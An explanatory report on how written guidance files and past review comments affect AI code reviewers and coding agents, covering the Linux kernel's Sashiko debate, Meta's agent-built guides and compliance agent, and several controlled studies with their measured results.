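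Stoakes hadn't known this. He conceded that Tso had a point, and joked that the link was luring him into correcting the guide. Mason replied that this was intentional, but that he had hoped Stoakes would correct all six memory management files. The exchange shows how easily unchecked guides can come into use. Stoakes was one of the people best qualified to check them, yet he had been reading Sashiko's reviews for weeks without knowing how most of the guides had been written.

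Stoakes's warning makes sense for a reviewer. Suppose a guide wrongly states that every caller of a function holds a certain lock. If a patch contains a bug involving a caller that doesn't, the model may detect the bug but leave it out of its review because of the guide, and nobody would see the omission. If the guide didn't mention the lock, the model might instead report a bug that doesn't exist, but a maintainer could read that report and reject it.

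An AI that drafts a guide from the code may also turn mistakes into rules, because the code often doesn't show what the developers intended. If several functions fail to check for the same error, the AI may describe this as normal practice, and the reviewer will then accept the next function that omits the check.

Mason's position is reasonable too, because a guide with one wrong statement may contain dozens of correct ones that prevent false alarms. Whether it helps overall depends on how many statements are wrong and how much damage they do, and nobody has measured either. Correcting a draft also takes an expert less time than writing a guide from scratch, and a flawed draft seems to have been an effective way to get Stoakes's attention. He remains "very much excited by and in favour of" AI review in general.

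### Who has time to write it down

Sean Christopherson, who maintains part of KVM, wanted the facts to go into the kernel's ordinary documentation. He argued that the right experts already review those files and can update them together with the code. He had long wanted detailed documentation of KVM's more difficult internals, and he did not mind if AI review was what finally provided the people and motivation to write it.

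Keeping the guides with the code would also help with older kernel versions, some of which developers maintain for years. Tso pointed out that each version could then include the facts that apply to it. A single collection kept outside the code would need more and more instructions that apply only before or after a particular version.

Stoakes doubted that anyone would do the writing. He wrote that the people who know enough to document the kernel are too busy, and that years of encouragement had not changed that. He thought prompts would be quicker to produce because they would receive less scrutiny than documentation. Less scrutiny makes it easier to get started, but it also makes the errors he had warned about more likely. Corbet describes the same difficulty with formal specifications of the kernel's interfaces. Most developers like the idea, but few are willing to create and maintain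 them.

Even when an expert finds time to write documentation, the code may change before the document is finished. In 2024, Stoakes drafted an explanation of the locks that protect a program's memory areas and asked Suren Baghdasaryan to check it. Baghdasaryan (2024) replied that he was changing one of those locks, including where the kernel stores it.

### The work of checking

Stoakes offered to give Sashiko feedback if it took little effort, and asked whether he could mark which parts of a review were useful, which wasn't possible in March. Gushchin planned to have Sashiko recognise and analyse developers' email replies, and thought it might eventually adjust its own prompts semi-automatically. Using email replies would save maintainers from filling in a separate form, but they would still have to decide whether each finding was correct.

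Correct findings also create work. Baghdasaryan had already collected approvals for a set of patches on memory locking when Sashiko flagged further issues. Baghdasaryan called them "pretty small but important" and fixed them, which improved the patches but meant asking Stoakes, a busy maintainer, to review those parts again.

The volume of patches is growing across the kernel. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that Torvalds, who created Linux, attributed the large number of fixes to AI review tools. People also use AI to write patches, which someone then has to review. One reviewer stepped back from memory management because of the time this wasted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

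Subsystems have tried to limit the burden in different ways. Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, expects authors to read and respond to Sashiko's reviews. Under the policy in *Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@*, Sashiko emails its reviews to the author and the KVM list. Authors don't have to reply unless a maintainer says otherwise, but they will probably have to fix any real flaw. The announcement describes the signal-to-noise ratio as "pretty solid", a better verdict than Stoakes gave in March for a different subsystem.

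Another approach is to have models check each other. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by August Jakub Kicinski and his colleagues were running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. This should remove errors that only one model makes. It won't help much if all the models are given the same mistaken guide, or if none of them has the hardware manual that would settle the question.

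### Tabba's proposal

Missing hardware knowledge is a particular problem in KVM, where the correct code depends on how the processor behaves. Marc Zyngier, who maintains KVM for Arm processors, complained on the mailing list about an agent that gets "creative about specifications". *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026) describes Sashiko confidently reporting a bug based on a processor feature that does not exist. Such a report is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. Tabba thinks a false report like this does more harm than a missed bug, because people will stop reading the reviews if it happens often enough.

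He blames guides with too little detail, which leave the model to guess. A better model would guess less, but maintainers can't do much about the model and can correct the guides. When he made his proposal, nobody was required to correct them. The guides were outside the kernel's source code, no one was named as responsible for them, and there was no check on their accuracy.

Tabba's own guides have caught real bugs, but some of their statements were wrong from the start, and others became wrong when someone changed the code. After Baghdasaryan's change to the memory locks, for example, a previously correct description of where the kernel stored the lock would have been wrong.

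Tabba proposes to treat the guides like code. Each guide would have a named owner in the file that lists the kernel's maintainers, who need not be the maintainer of the code. The owner would cite a specification or the source code for each claim, and link each rule to a real patch whose correct verdict is known. Rerunning the review on that patch would serve as a regression test.

A citation makes it easier to catch a statement that was wrong from the start, because a reviewer can look up the passage. It could also help catch statements that go out of date. If a rule cites a particular function, a simple program could alert the owner whenever someone changes that function. The test patch is less useful for catching outdated rules because it belongs to the older code, and the model may keep giving the verdict that was correct then even though the rule no longer applies.

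The test patches resemble the stored patients in ripple-down rules. But a ripple-down rules program always gives the same comment for the same patient, whereas Sashiko may review the same patch differently each time. A model that reaches the right verdict 70% of the time will usually pass a single run of a test, but will pass five runs in a row only about 17% of the time. An owner would therefore have to run each test repeatedly and watch for a fall in the success rate. Tabba acknowledges that no automatic check can guarantee that a model with a correct guide still reaches the right verdict.

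Finding people to maintain the written knowledge may be harder than writing tests. Digital needed a group of 12 people to look after XCON, and the kernel's experts are already short of time. Tabba offered to go first, with KVM on Arm processors. Trying this in one subsystem would at least show how many hours the job takes.

At a developers' meeting earlier in 2026, there was support for moving the guides into the kernel's source code, but the question of standards and responsibility remained open. Tabba submitted his proposal for a conference in Prague on 5–7 October, whose website lists the session as "not scheduled". In a separate, widely reported decision that month, the maintainers dropped the requirement to label patches written with AI help, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Torvalds had already said in July, in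 a dispute that began over Sashiko, that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects", as quoted in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026). Who should answer for the guides still appears to be undecided.

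## Guidance files for coding agents: Meta's data pipelines and controlled tests

In April 2026, Meta described a project in which AI agents did nearly all the work of finding a team's unwritten rules, writing them down and checking the result. The team's code runs one of Meta's large data-processing pipelines. It spans more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, and adding one data field means changing six subsystems and keeping them consistent. Meta's coding agents had guidance files for only about 5% of this code, and they often produced changes that compiled but were subtly wrong.

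Meta set more than 50 agents to work. Two of them mapped the code. Another 11 read every file and answered five questions about each module, a self-contained part of the code:

1. What does this module configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns cause builds to fail?
4. How does it depend on other modules?
5. What unwritten knowledge is buried in the code comments?

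Other agents turned the answers into 59 guidance files of 25 to 35 lines. Each file lists common commands, the three to five most important source files, non-obvious patterns, and related guidance files. A coding agent loads a guidance file only when it is relevant to the task.

The agents found more than 50 non-obvious patterns, including the rule against deleting deprecated values. In another pattern, one stage of the pipeline gives a field a temporary name and a later stage renames it. Using the wrong name makes code generation fail without an error message. The pipeline also has two configuration modes that use different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names silently produces wrong output. A reviewer would need to know both naming rules, because the faulty code looks fine.

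In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls (actions such as searching the code or opening a file). Meta also says that complex work that took about two days of research and asking engineers now takes about 30 minutes. The saving is plausible because agents that know where to look should search less. But neither figure measures whether the changes were correct, and six tasks is a very small sample.

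Three rounds of criticism by other agents raised the guides' average score from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Meta also verified that every file path in the guides exists, which is much easier than verifying a rule. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined AI reviewers of instruction files like these. The reviewers did best at spotting outdated statements, but found only 6–7% of them. They missed problems that take background knowledge to recognise. A false rule could therefore survive all three rounds, and Meta does not report a check by the engineers who know the pipeline.

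### What agents can recover from code

Meta's fifth question suggests that a few of these patterns were already written down in comments, where only someone looking at the right file would see them, although Meta says that nobody had recorded any before. An agent can work out others by comparing distant parts of the code. For example, few engineers ever have both stages open, but the renamed field is obvious to a reader who does.

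An agent can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose the pipeline waits 40 minutes before it processes a file, because one supplier often sends a corrected version within half an hour. An engineer could explain this in one sentence, but the code contains only the number. An agent can write "wait 40 minutes" in a guide, but an AI reviewer with that guide can't judge a proposal to wait only 20, or know that the delay became unnecessary when the supplier left. Worse, the agent may invent a plausible reason for the delay.

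Even knowledge that left a trace can go undocumented. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) had AI write guidance files for three open-source projects in the programming language Kotlin. An agent tried to redo past changes, and a second model revised the guidance based on the agent's mistakes. A maintainer of one project, Koog, read the results. One file included the fact that registering a new module means changing three files. Nobody had written this down before, and the maintainer called it "great and important".

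But another file left out the simplest way to define a tool in Koog and the team's method of avoiding duplicate code across platforms, which had taken them a while to work out. Both presumably appear in the code. The AI seems not to have identified which of the thousands of facts visible there had taken the team effort to work out, but an interviewer could ask them. The maintainer would have accepted the better file as a draft and then polished it.

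### Reviewers that use past review comments

Review comments often contain the reasons that code lacks, because a reviewer who objects to a change usually has to explain why. In *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history*, the software company Atlassian describes how it gives its AI reviewer access to these comments. The AI reviewer starts from the ticket that describes the work behind a proposed change and searches the same repository (a project's collection of code) for earlier tickets on similar work. If one is similar enough, the AI reviewer receives the code change that resolved it and colleagues' review discussion of that change.

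In one case, the AI reviewer flagged an unused class (a unit of code) because an earlier reviewer had called it dead code. It also objected that a program stored web responses without validating them, another point from a past discussion. The change's author acted on both comments.

Atlassian tested the method on customers' code changes for a week in March 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It mainly measured the share of the AI's comments that led the author to change the code.

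| | Reviews | Comments per review | Comments that led to a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past changes | 7,777 | 2.28 | 31.9% |
| Similar past change and its review comments | 875 | 2.11 | 41.9% |

Per 100 reviews, the number of comments authors acted on rose from about 73 to 88, and the number they did not act on fell from about 155 to 123. The past code change alone raised the share of comments acted on to 36.9%, about half the total gain.

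The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups may not be comparable. All 875 changes had a similar predecessor, but the size of the other group suggests that it included changes without one. Teams that link their tickets carefully and do a lot of similar work may also be more willing to act on comments.

An earlier test on stored changes avoided this problem by reviewing the same 220 changes with and without the extra material. Precision rose from 5.9% to 8.3% and recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, counting as correct only comments that matched a human reviewer's. Either gain could be due to chance. The 220 changes were only about 6% of those in Atlassian's collection, so most reviews would get no help from this method.

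### Turning review comments into rules

At GA technologies, a Japanese property-technology company, an AI reviewer called Kleene uses rules that a language model extracted from past human review comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chooses which comments to use. For each comment that passes some screening, a model reviews the original change without seeing the comment. If the model makes the same point within three attempts, no rule is needed. Of 974 comments tested this way, the model missed 627, or 64%.

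This test is a cheap way to find out what a model lacks, and Meta's project had nothing like it. It can't show whether the missing knowledge will ever be useful again, though. During 65 days of use, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply:

| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Had a chance to apply | 464 |
| Kleene cited the rule in a draft comment | 259 |
| Kleene kept at least one of those comments | 195 |
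| A code change followed | 94 |

A rule can be useful even if it never leads to a code change. Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that cited 12 of the rules, and 45 of them asked for no change. In 13 of those 45, the code already followed the rule. Some rules also include exceptions for when the reviewer should not comment, which should prevent false alarms.

The rules also contain much that no reviewer wrote. Kleene's comments relied on 56 separate clauses in those 12 rules. Only two were explicit in the original discussions, 38 added something to a point made there, and 16 matched nothing in them. In one discussion, a reviewer had suggested setting a maximum and minimum number of items in a list. The model added a reason, that an unlimited list could use up computing resources, and two months later Kleene cited that reason when criticising different code. The advice may be good,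 but it came from the model's general knowledge rather than from the company's experts.

To test whether the rewriting helps, the researchers created 20 code changes around five rules. Ten changes contained a fault that the reviewer should report, five involved a rule that no longer applied, and five fell under an exception to a rule. Claude Opus 5 reviewed each change with no extra knowledge, with the original discussion, or with the extracted rule.

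| Knowledge supplied | Faults fully reported, out of 10 | Wrong demands where the rule didn't apply, out of 5 | Wrong demands where an exception applied, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original discussion | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The raw discussion provided most of the benefit. One discussion was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. The model objected to a variable named "bk" when given that sentence, but accepted the name without it. In the two cases where the model needed the rule to identify the problem fully, it still noticed the problem when given the raw discussion, but described it incompletely.

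With the raw discussion, the model also made more wrong demands where an exception applied, probably because people who correct a colleague seldom list the exceptions. The extracted rules did list them, but in two of the five cases the researchers could not confirm the exception from the code. The model may therefore have got credit for respecting an exception that another model had made up. With so few cases, only the rise from three faults to eight is clearly more than chance.

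Companies can also train a model on their past code review comments. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (Begolli, Aksoy and Neider, 2025) tested this with comments from the German software company Lovion. The training helped, but human reviewers were still better on code changes that depended on context.

### Controlled tests of guidance files

Most controlled experiments have tested agents that write code or do other work, not agents that review it. The largest on coding, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which is named after a common type of guidance file. The researchers gave four agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less-known ones. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed a set of tests.

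Each agent worked once without a guidance file and once with a file that AI had written using the agent developer's recommended command. On the less-known projects, it also worked with the project developers' own file. Compared with no file, the AI-written files slightly lowered the success rate and the developers' files slightly raised it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. Guidance also raised the cost. For instance, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.30 per task on the popular projects without a file and $1.51 with an AI-written one.

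*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect when it tested two agents on 17 tasks from three Python projects. The experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement about 43% of the time.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. It tested skills, which are guidance files that may come with scripts and templates, on 87 tasks in eight fields. With skills written by people who knew the subject, the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In software engineering it rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. When three of the agents had to write their own skills first, they did worse than with no skills.

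| Study | Tasks | Guidance | Success compared with no guidance | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 300, popular Python projects | AI-written | −0.5% | +20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138, less-known Python projects | AI-written | −2% | +23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | The same 138 | Developers' own | +2.4% | Up to +19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 15, Python | Projects' own, always loaded | 53.3% → 55.6% | Little change in effort |
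| Khatri, Codex | 17, Python | Projects' own, always loaded | 58.8% → 56.9% | Little change in effort |
| Kozyrev and colleagues | 69, Kotlin | AI-written, then refined | 43 solved → 51 solved | 36–59% lower on two other tasks |
| Li and colleagues | 87, eight fields | Expert-written | 33.9% → 50.5% | Higher for some agents, lower for others |
| Li and colleagues, three agents | The same 87 | Written by the agent itself | 8.1 to 11.5 points lower | Not reported |

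A team should not expect the 16.6-point gain in *SkillsBench* from its own guides. The organisers wanted tasks that are much easier with skills, rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Their result shows that good guidance can help a lot on tasks where agents need it, but it does not measure how common those tasks are.

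The gain in the Kotlin study is also uncertain, because each project supplied only 20 to 26 test tasks and the improvement in each of the three was indistinguishable from the agent's ordinary variation between runs. With a second way of refining the files, the agent solved only one more task overall. Refining a file cost between $182 and $485.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested the effect of giving AI code reviewers more of the surrounding code. With only a summary and the changed lines, eight models found 15–31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 changes. All eight did worse with more context. Kumar blames diluted attention, but the longest prompts held only about 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 2,000 for the shortest, so the content of the extra text may have mattered more than its length. Kumar didn't test expert guidance, but the result is a warning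 that extra material can make a reviewer worse.

### Why the results differ

Much of the text in AI-written guides repeats what an agent can easily find for itself. In research by Gloaguen and colleagues, three of the four models included a project overview in nearly all the guides they wrote, but agents with an overview took just as long to reach the files they needed to change. Kozyrev and colleagues cite another result from that research, that the AI-written guides raised success by 2.7% once the experimenters had removed the projects' other documentation. The guides seem to have become useful when they no longer duplicated that documentation.

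Agents also obey instructions that a task doesn't require. When a guide mentioned the Python tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With guides, they ran more tests, searched more files and did more reasoning. Careful testing is good practice, but it costs money even when the first attempt was right.

Specific instructions can save work too. One project in Khatri's experiment included a warning that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. An agent can't learn this from reading the code, and one line is enough to state it. With the warning always loaded, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner.

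When a model writes its own guide, the guide can contain only what the model already knows or can work out, and any mistakes in it become instructions. In one *SkillsBench* task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. It had confidently written in its guide that the measurements were in millimetres, and had included a conversion. The agent followed the guide and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, though every other step was correct. The expert's guide warned against assuming millimetres.

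The tasks differ as well. In another *SkillsBench* task, agents had to identify flooding from river records. They succeeded 1.9% of the time without help and 68.5% with a skill that named the standard US method for estimating flood frequency. Khatri, by contrast, examined four near-misses and concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill rather than knowledge. That isn't entirely convincing, because in one of the four the agent retried after a login had expired instead of renewing it beforehand. If the team always renews logins early, a guide could have included that rule.

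A bigger limitation for anyone building a reviewer is that all these experiments on written guidance for coding grade the work by running tests. An agent could delete a deprecated value, pass every test and be counted as successful. A rule against such deletions also matters only occasionally. If one task in 50 touches a deprecated value, a perfect guide to deprecated values can raise the success rate by at most two percentage points. Researchers would need thousands of tasks to detect that improvement, even though preventing a single deletion could justify the whole guide.

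Length probably matters too. In *SkillsBench*, short skills raised success by 19.0 points and medium-length ones by 21.5, while the most exhaustive ones raised it by 0.7. The last figure is uncertain because only five tasks had skills that long. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of length.

### Meta's answer to the negative findings

Meta argues that the research showing harm from AI-written guides used projects such as Django, a popular Python framework, which models have already learned about in training. Meta's own pipeline is private, so no model has learned its rules. Meta also says its guides avoid the problems the research identified because they are short, agents load them only when relevant, and other agents check their quality.

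The point about private code is reasonable, and the Kleene experiment supports it. GA technologies' code and discussions are private too, and a single past discussion raised the number of faults reported from three to eight. But the projects' fame explains only part of the negative result, because AI-written guides also failed to help on the 138 tasks from less-known projects. Those projects were still public, and much of what the guides contained was also in the code and documentation. A guide seems to help when it contains something the agent needs and can't easily find. Meta's rule about deprecated values may well qualify, but a description of what each module configures may not.

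Meta hasn't published a comparison of how many correct changes agents make with and without its guides, so its answer explains why the guides might work but doesn't show that they do. It says the cost of not providing guidance is "measurably higher", but it measured only tool calls and tokens.

Loading guides only when relevant also creates a risk, because the agent may not recognise that it needs one. In *SkillsBench*, agents opened an expert-written skill in 46–99% of runs, depending on the model and software. But each task came with skills chosen for it, and *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that agents in practice choose from whatever collection is installed. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by two agents that had written their own skills in advance. In ten of the runs, they found no sign that the agent had looked at those skills.

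A reviewer is especially likely to miss a guide in this way. An agent adding a data field has an obvious reason to look for instructions, but nothing about a change that removes a few unused values suggests that a reviewer should look for any. Meta could reduce the risk by loading the guide automatically whenever a change touches the files it describes.

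## Reviewing compliance decisions: an agent at Meta that learns from corrections

In September 2026, Meta described another agent, which uses an index to find the guidance for each kind of question. The agent assesses whether products meet the laws and internal rules in one area of compliance, which the company doesn't name. Meta says that in such work the same questions can come up in hundreds of product reviews, and that an expert's assessment takes days of research. When an expert corrects the agent, other agents work out what went wrong and edit its files. An expert approves each edit before it takes effect.

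### Facts in one set of files, procedures in another

The agent's knowledge is in more than 200 files. A separate process condenses the company's documents into these files in advance, so the agent doesn't have to work out the company's position each time. The examples in the table come from an imaginary company that sells hospital equipment and has rules about buying meals for customers.

| Kind of file | What it contains | Invented example |
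|---|---|---|
| Position | How the company has decided to interpret a question, with limits and exceptions | A meal under $100 needs no approval unless the guest is a public official. Refreshments at a meeting in the company's offices never need approval. |
| Vocabulary | One agreed definition of each term | "Public official" includes anyone who works for a state-owned hospital. |
| Routing index | Which positions and procedures apply to which requests | For a request that mentions a meal, use the position and procedure on meals. |
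| Gateway | A test that a request must pass before the agent applies specialised rules | Is the company paying for someone outside it? If not, the rules on meals don't apply. |

Each file also lists the files it depends on and the files that depend on it. If the company changes its definition of a public official, anyone can trace which positions the change might affect. Documents that matter only occasionally, such as old decisions and product specifications, stay outside this collection, and the agent searches them when it needs to.

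Knowledge that exists only in experts' heads has to enter later, through their corrections.

The agent's procedures are in separate files, which Meta calls recipes. A recipe sets out what to examine first, which knowledge files to load at each step, how to decide, and when the analysis is complete. It contains no facts about the subject. The equipment company's recipe for meals might have three steps:

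1. Look up the spending limit.
2. If the meal costs less than the limit, report that it needs no approval and stop.
3. Otherwise, check who the guest is and apply the position for that kind of guest.

If the company lowers its limit to $50, someone edits only one position, and if the steps are in the wrong order, someone edits only the recipe. Keeping positions and recipes separate also makes mistakes easier to trace and lets the agent load only what each step needs. An early version used one long instruction file and loaded many loosely relevant documents. After Meta divided the work into recipes, the agent used about 80% fewer tokens per turn.

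The separation between method and rules is incomplete. Step 2 of the invented recipe looks like part of a method, but it assumes that the company's rules allow a cheap meal whoever the guest is.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

In the invented case, a salesperson wants to buy a $90 dinner for the purchasing manager of a state-owned hospital. The agent reports that the dinner needs no approval because $90 is below the limit. A compliance expert replies that it does need approval, because employees of state-owned hospitals are public officials.

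Meta first tried to diagnose corrections by their conversational form. If the expert supplied information, the system attributed the error to a fact missing from its files, and if the expert redirected the agent, to a faulty procedure. The compliance expert supplied a fact, so this method would have added it to the files, even though the vocabulary file already contains it. The agent went wrong because it stopped at step 2, and adding the fact would not prevent it from stopping there again.

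The method can also make the opposite mistake, treating a faulty definition as a problem with procedure. Suppose the expert had written, "Check who the guest is first." If the definition of a public official left out state-owned hospitals, the agent could follow that advice and still give the wrong answer. Experts respond to the agent's answer, often without knowing which files it has read, so their wording is poor evidence of what needs fixing. Ripple-down rules avoided this problem by attaching each correction to the rule that had produced the mistake.

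The system now extracts every substantive point the expert made, along with a record of which files the agent loaded, when, and how it used them. It then reads the files and checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from its materials.

| What the system finds in the invented case | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The definition includes state-owned hospitals, but the agent stopped before reading it | Faulty procedure | Edit the recipe |
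| The definition mentions only ministries and government agencies | Missing knowledge | Edit the definition |
| Experts disagree about whether hospital staff are public officials | Ambiguity | Ask the experts to discuss it |

Meta doesn't explain how the system detects disagreement between experts, which a single correction can't show. The system might check whether the correction contradicts an existing position or an earlier correction. If it misses a disagreement, it could treat one expert's opinion as company policy.

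### From diagnosis to an approved edit

In the invented case, the verdict is that the procedure is faulty. Several agents then look for the smallest edit that would fix it, checking for conflicts with existing positions, duplicated text and effects on other files. Suppose they propose a new first step for the recipe: if the guest is a public official, require approval and stop.

Another agent criticises the proposed edit. It starts a fresh session and isn't given the reasons for the edit, so the first group's argument can't influence it. Presumably it can also read the existing files, since its job includes looking for contradictions. It points out that the new step would require approval for a cup of coffee served to an official at a meeting, which the company's position allows. The first group changes the edit so that it only moves the check on the guest to the beginning, and the position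 still determines what needs approval.

If this critic and the other agents all run on the same language model, they may share weaknesses from its training. In that case, Meta's claim that the critic can't inherit the other agents' blind spots is too strong. An ordinary program also checks the edit for mechanical faults, such as references to files that don't exist.

The next step is a blind replay, in which the agent receives the original request again without being told that it is a test. A separate model, which is not shown the changes to the files, judges the new answer against the expert's correction. The edit passes if the agent's new answer is that the dinner needs approval.

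Replay shows only that the agent handles this dinner correctly. An edit that required approval only for staff of this one hospital would also pass. The system could catch that by also testing a dinner for someone from a different state-owned hospital, but Meta describes replaying only the original request.

The system then runs regression tests on questions with known answers. One might ask whether a $90 dinner for the manager of a private clinic needs approval, and the answer should still be no. When several answers could be right, a language model checks whether the agent's answer meets the criteria.

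If an edit fails either kind of test, the agents try again, which gives bad edits more chances to pass. If each bad edit has a 20% chance of passing and the agents keep producing equally bad ones, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass.

Finally, an expert reads the proposed edit and a record of how the system arrived at it, then approves or rejects the edit. Meta says an expert can do this in 30 seconds, which is long enough to see that a step has moved but probably too short to think through every kind of request the edit affects. If the expert approves it, the dinner request and its correct answer are added to the regression tests.

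### Mistakes that fit none of the verdicts

A language model can make a mistake even when its files and procedure are sound. The attribution test classifies such a mistake as a fault in the procedure, so the system may edit a procedure that didn't need changing.

Banks compare their customers' names with sanctions lists, and someone must decide whether each possible match is the listed person. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts* (Huyut, 2026) reports that one model wrongly cleared 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, the model cleared the person even though its own assessment of the name and date of birth supported sending the case to an investigator.

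*GraphSkillAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, 2026) deals with this by adding two verdicts that leave the files unchanged, a one-off slip and insufficient evidence. The system learns from failures in answering questions, solving mathematics problems and reading documents. To test whether the diagnosis mattered, the researchers applied edits to randomly chosen targets of a suitable type instead of the diagnosed ones. Accuracy was higher with the diagnosed targets, by 3.2, 6.0 and 1.5 percentage points respectively on the three kinds of task. Meta has published no comparable test of its diagnoses.

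Sometimes an agent can't get information that a person could look up. *SkillEvo* (2026), which concerns customer support, classes this as a capability limit that no edit to the agent's knowledge can fix. In the invented case, the request might give only the hospital's name. If the agent can't find out who owns the hospital, even a perfect definition of "public official" won't help, and the company needs to add a question to its request form.

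### Leaving the decision with people

Meta keeps experts in charge both while the agent works and when its files change. At set points in the analysis, called checkpoints, the agent shows its reasoning so far, and an expert can confirm it, correct it or redirect the analysis. In the invented case, a checkpoint after the recipe's second step would let the expert see that the agent had not considered who the guest was.

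The agent also escalates a question to an expert when the request leaves out something important or the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. A state-owned hospital run by a private company would be an example. The expert chooses an interpretation, and the agent continues the analysis from there. The system learns from corrections made at both checkpoints and escalations.

Escalation depends on the agent recognising that a question is difficult. In the original dinner case, the agent had found a limit and a price below it, so it had no reason to ask for help. Huyut concludes that people should check a sample of the alerts a model clears, because the model can wrongly clear a listed person and no one would otherwise review the alert. The same reasoning supports checking a sample of the decisions Meta's agent makes without escalating.

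### Six weeks of results

Meta reports results from three rounds of development over six weeks. Experts rated the agent's output useful "almost all the time", individual assessments took minutes instead of days, and the edits caused "zero regressions". Meta doesn't give the number of assessments, experts or corrections. InfoQ's *Meta's Recipe for Building Agents as "Organizational Second Brains"* (2026) notes that the reported improvements are based on Meta's own evaluation.

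Usefulness is a weak measure of whether an assessment is correct. If experts corrected the agent at checkpoints before rating its output, they were partly rating their own work. People can also find advice helpful when it makes little difference. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found this at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. In 95% of cases, they said the comments helped them provide better care.

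Physicians examined the same patients and compared the two plans without being told which was which. They found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Other doctors judged the plans for 59 of the patients from written notes, and found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. These patients were chosen mainly because the examining physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans. For the same 59 patients, the share of plans in which the examining physicians found errors fell by only about four points, which could also be chance.

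Meta's experts had more training than the health workers and may be better judges of advice. But a well-written assessment can leave out an important fact, and any rater who hasn't investigated the case will have trouble noticing, as the doctors who saw only notes did.

"Zero regressions" means that the edits broke nothing in the system's own tests. This result follows largely from the system's design, since it rejects edits that fail those tests. The edits may still have spoiled answers to questions outside the tests. Suppose the regression tests contain 200 questions that are typical of real ones. An edit that spoils the answers to 1% of real questions has a 13% chance of affecting none of the 200. If the edit spoils one answer in 1,000, the chance rises to 82%.

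The tests may also contain mistakes. Huyut set a safety standard in advance, under which a model could miss at most two percentage points more of the listed people than a simple rule did. All three models passed, but Huyut then discovered that 21 of the supposedly listed customers had the wrong dates of birth, so the rule had correctly cleared them. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6–2.2%, and none of the models met the standard.

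Another weakness is that Meta relies on language models as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave AI-written answers in a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official committee did, and missed many of the flaws the committee found. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), the best model gave the same score for compliance with AI regulation as the median human expert on 60% of excerpts, and some models tended to score compliance too high.

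The judge in *BenGER* (2026) did better, with scores for answers to German legal problems that correlated at 0.76 with those of blinded human reviewers. But in a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert, it passed for answers written by people and failed for answers written by AI, the kind Meta's judge has to assess. A lenient judge could approve a faulty edit at replay and then miss the damage in the regression tests.

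### A controlled test in debt cases

The best recent measurements of AI-assisted review come from a study of court cases. When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff then check whether the company's documents meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff have about four minutes per case.

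*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant built for this work. Legal experts wrote instructions for checking seven requirements and revised the instructions over several rounds with the court's judges and attorneys. The assistant, which uses GPT-4.1, finds relevant passages, confirms that they appear in the case documents, and recommends a verdict on each requirement, with citations.

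The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. They counted a judgment as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three research assistants who had checked each case independently. Students with the assistant judged 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students working alone, and took 26% less time per requirement. The assistant alone would have scored about 93%.

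| Requirement | Faults in 204 reviews | Precision without → with AI | Recall without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment documented and claim filed in time | 32 | 41% → 57% | 91% → 97% |
| Debtor's address documented | 19 | 34% → 57% | 68% → 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 18 | 46% → 49% | 61% → 94% |
| Balance of the debt documented | 14 | 30% → 57% | 79% → 86% |
| Every owner of the debt documented | 6 | 12% → 21% | 50% → 50% |

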